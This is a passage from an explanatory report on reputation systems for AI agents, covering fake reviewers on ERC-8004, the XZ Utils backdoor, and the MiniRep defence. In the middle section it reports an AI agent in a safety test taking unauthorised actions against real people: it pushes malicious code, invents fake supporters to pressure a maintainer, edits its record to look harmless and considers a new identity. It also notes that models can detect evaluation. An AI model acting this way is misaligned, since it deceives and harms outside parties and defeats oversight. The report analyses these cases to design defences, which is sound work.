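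Some groups of reviewers behaved too similarly for coincidence to be likely. On BNB Smart Chain, one address had funded 20 reviewers who posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 addresses. Each address gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of the addresses did nothing afterwards. The main count excludes smart contracts as funders, so it wouldn't have linked these 80 addresses through that contract. The method can therefore miss obvious fakes as well as wrongly flag honest reviewers.

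Payment records leave the same uncertainty. On Base, flagged reviewers posted 92.6% of the 770 ratings that came with a claimed proof of payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Yet at least 669 of the 770 cited an authorisation that matched a real payment. The reviewers may have paid their own agents or cited someone else's payment, but some could have been genuine customers who shared a funder.

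Among agents rated by both reviewers flagged as coordinated and other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, flagged ratings were more common among agents that looked usable. Of the rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, 81% had flagged ratings, compared with 26% of all rated agents. A buyer who skipped placeholder agents would therefore have been more likely to see a manipulated score.

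### What the standard promises

The ERC-8004 specification warns that combining everybody's ratings invites Sybil attacks, and its summary function works only if the caller lists the reviewers to include. Its designers expect other developers to build services that judge reviewers and calculate better scores than the raw average. Xiong and colleagues reported that no general system of this kind had emerged yet, although a service called Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base.

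This is a fair defence of the standard. Asking the caller to choose reviewers also fits Cheng and Friedman's result, because it gives the score a starting point. But a newcomer to the market doesn't know which reviewers to choose, and if it includes them all, it gets the average that the designers warned about.

The number of AI agents registered in blockchain-based markets has kept growing, passing 550,000 by October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. They still describe ERC-8004 as a proposed standard and list Sybil manipulation among its known risks.

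Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes for the next version:

- a standard test that separates working agents from placeholders
- a fixed unit and range for each type of rating
- a median or trimmed mean, with a limit on each reviewer's influence (one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times)
- a verified payment or completed task behind each rating
- a cost that rises with a rating's influence, such as a bond posted by the reviewer
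- a limit on the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder

They sent their findings to the Ethereum team but didn't test these changes. The limit on shared funders would probably work best at first. Once attackers knew about it, they could fund each address from a different source, while honest customers of a large exchange would still have to share one limit.

### Comparing the remedies

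Suppose the rival haulier wants 100 fake reviewers to praise one of its agents. The table shows what it would need under different rules, with invented prices for the entry fee and the purchase:

| Rule | What 100 fake reviewers need | What an honest newcomer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Posting fee only, at Base's median | $0.27 | Less than a cent |
| Entry fee of £5 | £500 | £5 |
| Proof of a £10 purchase, with 3% commission | £30 in commission | A £10 purchase |
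| One credential per person | 100 people willing to help | A credential |
| Trust measured from known agents | Enough links from honest agents | At least one such link |

An entry fee deters an attacker only if it exceeds what a fake identity can earn. If delaying the firm's lorries is worth £2,000 to the rival, ten £5 fees won't deter the rival, but a £200 fee would keep out a witness who reports one closure a year. Traupman mentions asking new users to solve a computational puzzle or pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out. Douceur showed that puzzles favour attackers with more computing power, and a CAPTCHA that worked would also shut out honest AI agents. Limiting how many ratings each identity can post doesn't replace a fee because, as Prost points out, an attacker with free identities can use more of them.

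The rival can get around a proof-of-purchase rule by buying from itself. The £1,000 that its 100 reviewers spend returns to the rival, apart from the commission. Checking that the payment happened stops invented receipts, but the network also has to check that the buyer and seller are separate, which is the original problem. The rule doesn't suit road reports either, since reporting on a bridge doesn't involve a purchase. A photograph signed by the camera would be closer to a receipt there.

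Personhood credentials come closest to Douceur's central authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. According to the survey, in practice somebody has to check each person manually or face to face, which is slow and expensive in a large system, and the issuer has to find and revoke stolen identities. Credentials also don't prevent collusive praise, in which separate people agree to recommend one another, so ten real hauliers with valid credentials could still praise each other this way.

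Measuring trust from known agents works against both fake identities and rings. In the example with the two £10 links, the limit would still be £20 if the rival's agents belonged to ten different people. But this protection depends on how carefully honest agents extend trust. The rival could do good work for the bus company until it earned a larger link, or steal the bus company's key. Different starting points also produce different scores, so an agent can't have one score that applies in every market.

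The firm could combine these remedies by giving little weight to agents without links, letting newcomers earn a small link with a fee or a credential, and raising the limit only after jobs it has checked. Prost proposes a stricter combination for scientific publishing, called MagMell, in which an author's reputation is the lowest of several separate scores, so an attacker gains nothing by inflating the others alone. In simulations with artificial data, networks of fakes and rings of colluding authors lost rank once they went beyond small-scale manipulation. The ranking also became a poorer guide to the quality of honest authors' work, since one weak score can hold back an author who does well on all the others.

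## Abusing, escaping and inheriting a good record

An agent that can't fake a good record can still earn one and then misuse it. The rival haulier could send the firm accurate road reports for a year, then invent a closure on a morning when a delay would lose the firm its biggest customer. Whether the haulier profits depends on how much it gains from the lie and how much it would have earned by keeping its good name.

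### When honesty pays

Suppose a drone operator makes a profit of £10 on each inspection, and every client will drop it for good if it cheats once. Future profits are worth less to the operator than money today, partly because it may go out of business before it earns them. The discount factor, δ, expresses this as the value today of £1 earned on the next job. If δ is 0.95, the profit on the next job is worth £9.50 today, the profit on the one after that is worth £9.03, and so on. Together, all the future profits are worth:

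10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 10 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 190

Cheating therefore pays only if it brings in more than £190 on top of the normal profit. In general, honesty pays when:

one-time gain ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × profit per period

The limit depends heavily on δ. It would be £990 at δ = 0.99 but only £40 at δ = 0.8, so an operator that expects to be around for years has much more reason to be honest than one that may soon close.

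The limit also depends on the chance of getting caught. If clients discover only half of all frauds, the operator risks only half of its future profits on average, and the limit falls to £95.

A good reputation also has to bring in profit. If competition cut the operator's profit to £1 a job, the limit would fall from £190 to £19. A client that always picks the cheapest inspector may therefore weaken the inspector's reason to fly the drone.

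### Small jobs and last jobs

The formula doesn't include the number of jobs the operator has already done well. After 1,000 honest inspections, the operator would have a beta score of 0.999, but it would still profit from a fake inspection that brought in £500. Its record suggests that it is competent, and perhaps honest by habit, but the record comes from jobs where it would have gained little by cheating.

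The operator might not even lose its good reputation. If clients weight all ratings equally, one fraud after 99 good jobs lowers its beta score from 0.99 to 0.98. If they weight each rating by the value of the job, and the fraudulent job was worth 500 times as much as each of the others, the score falls to 0.17.

The firm can also limit how much it entrusts to the operator at once, so that the operator can never gain more than £190 by cheating. That limit should rise when the operator can expect more future business, not just because it has completed more jobs.

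A known end date reduces the future business that keeps the operator honest. If it plans to close after a certain number of jobs, the limit becomes 190 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), where n is the number of jobs left after the current one:

| Jobs left after this one | Largest gain that doesn't make cheating pay |
|---|---|
| No planned end | £190 |
| 50 | £175 |
| 20 | £122 |
| 10 | £76 |
| 5 | £43 |
| 1 | £9.50 |
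| 0 | £0 |

These limits are too high if the client also knows the date. The client would expect the operator to cheat on the last job, so it wouldn't offer that job. The job before it would then be the last, so the client wouldn't offer that one either, and so on back to the first. But a client that thinks the operator may be honest on principle will keep hiring it, which gives even a dishonest operator a reason to behave well until near the end.

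AI agents often have end dates. A developer may announce that it will retire a model, or an agent may have a deadline for its task. An owner that will stay in business under the same name still has a reputation to lose, so it makes sense to record the agent's conduct against the owner as well.

### Two years of good work on XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free compression software included in most versions of Linux. For years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. In the spring of 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Tan more responsibility, and by March 2023 Tan was publishing new versions.

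In February and March 2024, Tan published two versions with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many of the servers that installed them. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor on 29 March, after investigating why logins to a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. By then the versions had mostly reached test editions of Linux, and few ordinary servers had them.

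Nobody has publicly established who Tan was. The accounts that pressured Collin had almost no other history online, so they may have belonged to the same operation.

Maintaining XZ Utils paid nothing, while secret access to servers around the world could be worth a fortune to a criminal or a government. A good reputation in the project could never have been worth as much. Whoever was behind the name had to do two years of useful work to get into a position to publish the backdoor.

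Vouching wouldn't have stopped this, because in 2023 any maintainer who knew Tan's work could have sincerely recommended it. Reviewing the public source code might not have stopped it either, since a crucial part of the backdoor was only in the packages that Tan released. Freund found the backdoor by measuring what the software did, without needing to suspect its maintainer.

### An AI agent with invented supporters

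In July 2026, an AI agent also tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but took days rather than years. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could break into a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project unrelated to the test. The agent then created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code.

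Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the invented supporters claimed without basis that the code was safe. The maintainer still refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI warned that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that a mistake in the instructions had told Mythos 5 the intended solution was off limits. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because AISI says the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it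 needed.

AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-up studies on 23 October. AISI (2026) treated the incident as an alignment failure, meaning the model didn't reliably act as intended or respect its limits. Anthropic called the use of fake supporters a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its own tests, though it said the model was trying to complete its task and wasn't pursuing goals of its own.

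The two studies differ on how much a warning helps. AISI edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to make clear that the target was a real person outside the test. This didn't reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Infobae reports that when Anthropic replayed the original incident with a warning added to the model's notes before the attack began, the model attacked in 13% of replays, down from 83%. But once an attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when given explicit evidence that the developers were real. Differences in the wording or timing of the warnings may explain the disagreement.

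Asking the model about its conduct was also a poor check. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. The paper found similar results in other developers' models. A recipient should therefore give more weight to what an agent has done than to what it says it would do.

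The honesty condition had little effect on this agent. It earned no profit from a good name, its fake accounts were disposable, and its session ended when its time ran out. The people who could lose a reputation were at AISI and Anthropic, and neither organization had wanted the attack. A bad record can still warn others about a model and give its developer a reason to improve it, but it won't reliably deter the model.

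### When trusted agents start lying

Zhang and colleagues, who designed MiniRep to combine AI agents' answers, show how dishonest agents with strong records can outvote an honest majority. In their example, agents have to find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Seven honest agents give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three dishonest agents all answer (3, 1). If each dishonest agent has a weight of 0.9 and each honest one has 0.3, the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.1.

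MiniRep examines the answers before combining them. It measures how much support each answer has from the other agents, without treating copies of one model as independent. A small AI model then checks each answer against the public evidence, meaning the information every agent received with the task. Here the equation is enough evidence, because rewriting it as (x − 3)² + (y + 1)² = 19 shows that the centre is (3, −1). A separate program looks for signs of manipulation, such as an attempt to override instructions.

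MiniRep uses these results to adjust each agent's weight, and it blocks an answer for that task if the answer looks bad enough. It then selects seven of the ten agents and combines their answers. MiniRep adds the same evidence to the agents' records only after the group's answer is final.

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep against seven kinds of attack, always with three dishonest agents out of ten. The table compares its average accuracy with that of the best of seven alternatives:

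| Task | Best alternative, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best alternative, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Programming | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Labelling emotions in text | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |

MiniRep's lead in mathematics was about 7.5 percentage points with or without an attack. This suggests that its advantage came more from choosing better answers in general than from resisting dishonest agents. On emotions, MiniRep did slightly worse than the best alternative, with or without an attack, when partly correct answers earned partial credit.

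In two of the attacks, the dishonest agents first answered honestly to build up their records. On programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight such tests, tied in two and lost one. Each test had only 100 tasks, so its winning margins of one to three points amount to one to three tasks.

A mathematics problem contains everything needed to check the answer, but to check a report that a bridge is closed, the haulage firm would need public evidence from outside the message, for example from the traffic camera. MiniRep's use of agreement also helps only while most of the independent agents are honest.

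### Starting again under a new name

Nobody will trust Jia Tan again, but whoever used that name can choose another. Dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one is called whitewashing. When its malicious code was challenged in public, the agent in the AISI test edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

When agents can get new names for free, a bad reputation can't leave them worse off than newcomers. If newcomers start with a beta score of 0.5, an agent whose score falls below that can return under a new name. The drone operator therefore risks only the difference between what it would earn under its old name and under a new one, rather than the full £190 of future profit. If clients treat newcomers as well as established operators, that difference is zero, and any gain makes cheating worthwhile.

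*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large community whose members meet in random pairs and can either cooperate or cheat. Members leave over time and newcomers replace them, and anyone can return under a new name for free. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning they accept poor treatment from established members until they become established themselves. Anyone who cheats and changes names has to go through that treatment again.

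Friedman and Resnick proved that when members also make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement can produce much more cooperation than this one. A community can't simply decide to welcome strangers, because cheats would change their names and return as strangers. Honest newcomers are therefore worse off when people can change names freely.

That cost can be large. Suppose drone operators make no profit on their first ten jobs. A cheat who starts again loses £76, the same as for ten remaining jobs in the table of end dates, so the rule deters cheating that gains up to £76. But if 5% of operators leave after each job and newcomers replace them, which makes δ 0.95, then 40% of operators are working without profit at any time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

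Friedman and Resnick also discuss charging entry fees and giving members free pseudonyms they can't replace. They show how encryption could keep these pseudonyms anonymous. Personhood credentials apply much the same idea, and an owner's credential could also cover their AI agents.

### What an AI agent's record belongs to

An agent can escape a bad record by changing its name. It can also keep a good record under the same name after the system behind it has changed. For example, the witness's assistant may get a new model, new instructions or a new owner and still sign with the same key. Its past reports are then weaker evidence that its next one will be reliable.

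The AISI incident shows how much behaviour depends on the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. If one of those three had replaced Mythos 5 behind the same account, the old record would have made it look far more dangerous than it was. An old record can also make a replacement model look safer than it is. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

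Instructions can affect an agent's behavior as much as the model does. Anthropic's early warning cut the attack rate from 83% to 13% without changing the model, so a hash of the model's parameters would have stayed the same.

A new owner may keep the model and the instructions but use the agent for something else. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents in a future market may act for people and organisations whose aims the other parties don't know. If the rival haulier bought the assistant's service, it could have the assistant keep sending accurate reports about every bridge except the ones on the firm's routes.

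A dishonest buyer may be willing to pay more for a good name than an honest one. Counting the first job, the drone operator's name is worth £200 to a buyer who would use it honestly, but £510 to one who plans a single fraud that brings in £500 on top of the usual £10. A ban on selling names would prevent this, but owners who couldn't sell a good name would have less reason to behave well before they retire.

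The firm could keep part of the record after a change. A new model mainly affects whether the assistant reads signs and photographs correctly, so its accuracy needs testing again. The owner's history of admitting and paying for mistakes remains useful. After a sale, the accuracy record may still hold, but the new owner's honesty is unknown. New instructions can affect both accuracy and honesty.

One way to do this is to reduce the weight of the old ratings. Suppose the assistant has 80 good ratings and 20 bad ones when its owner installs a new model. If the firm keeps a tenth of their weight, they count as 8 good and 2 bad. The assistant's beta score falls only from 0.79 to 0.75, but new ratings move it much faster. Ten bad reports in a row would lower the score to 0.41, compared with 0.72 if the full record had been kept.

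Owners shouldn't be able to choose which records survive. Otherwise they would keep an agent's name after a good year and announce a "completely new" agent after a bad one. Recording serious misconduct against the owner as well as the agent would prevent this. But an owner who really has fixed a fault would still suffer for it, and may have less reason to pay for the repair.

### Many copies, one name

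A single name can also cover thousands of copies running at once. In the AISI test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. Anyone looking at those accounts would have seen one user, although separate agents had used them.

Pooling the copies' records makes sense when they use the same model and instructions. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If every run had a separate record, the next one would start with no history, even though the earlier runs are good evidence of how it may behave under similar conditions.

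A pooled record can hide one copy's bad behaviour. Suppose 100 hauliers each run a copy of the same assistant, and each copy has sent ten good reports. If one haulier tells its copy to invent a closure, the shared beta score falls from 0.999 to 0.998. If the copy were scored separately, its score would fall from 0.92 to 0.85. A pooled record gives the dishonest haulier little reason to be honest, because it keeps the gain from the lie while the other 99 share the damage.

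The firm could judge the model's accuracy from the pooled record, and honesty from a separate record for each haulier. Each copy would need its own key, tied to the haulier that gives it instructions. A new haulier's copy could then start with the model's record for accuracy but would have to earn its own record for honesty.

All of this depends on the firm finding out about changes. The firm could require owners to sign a statement of which model and instructions they use, and treat a false statement as misconduct. It could also catch secret changes by asking questions with known answers. These questions should look exactly like ordinary requests, because Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that advanced models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.
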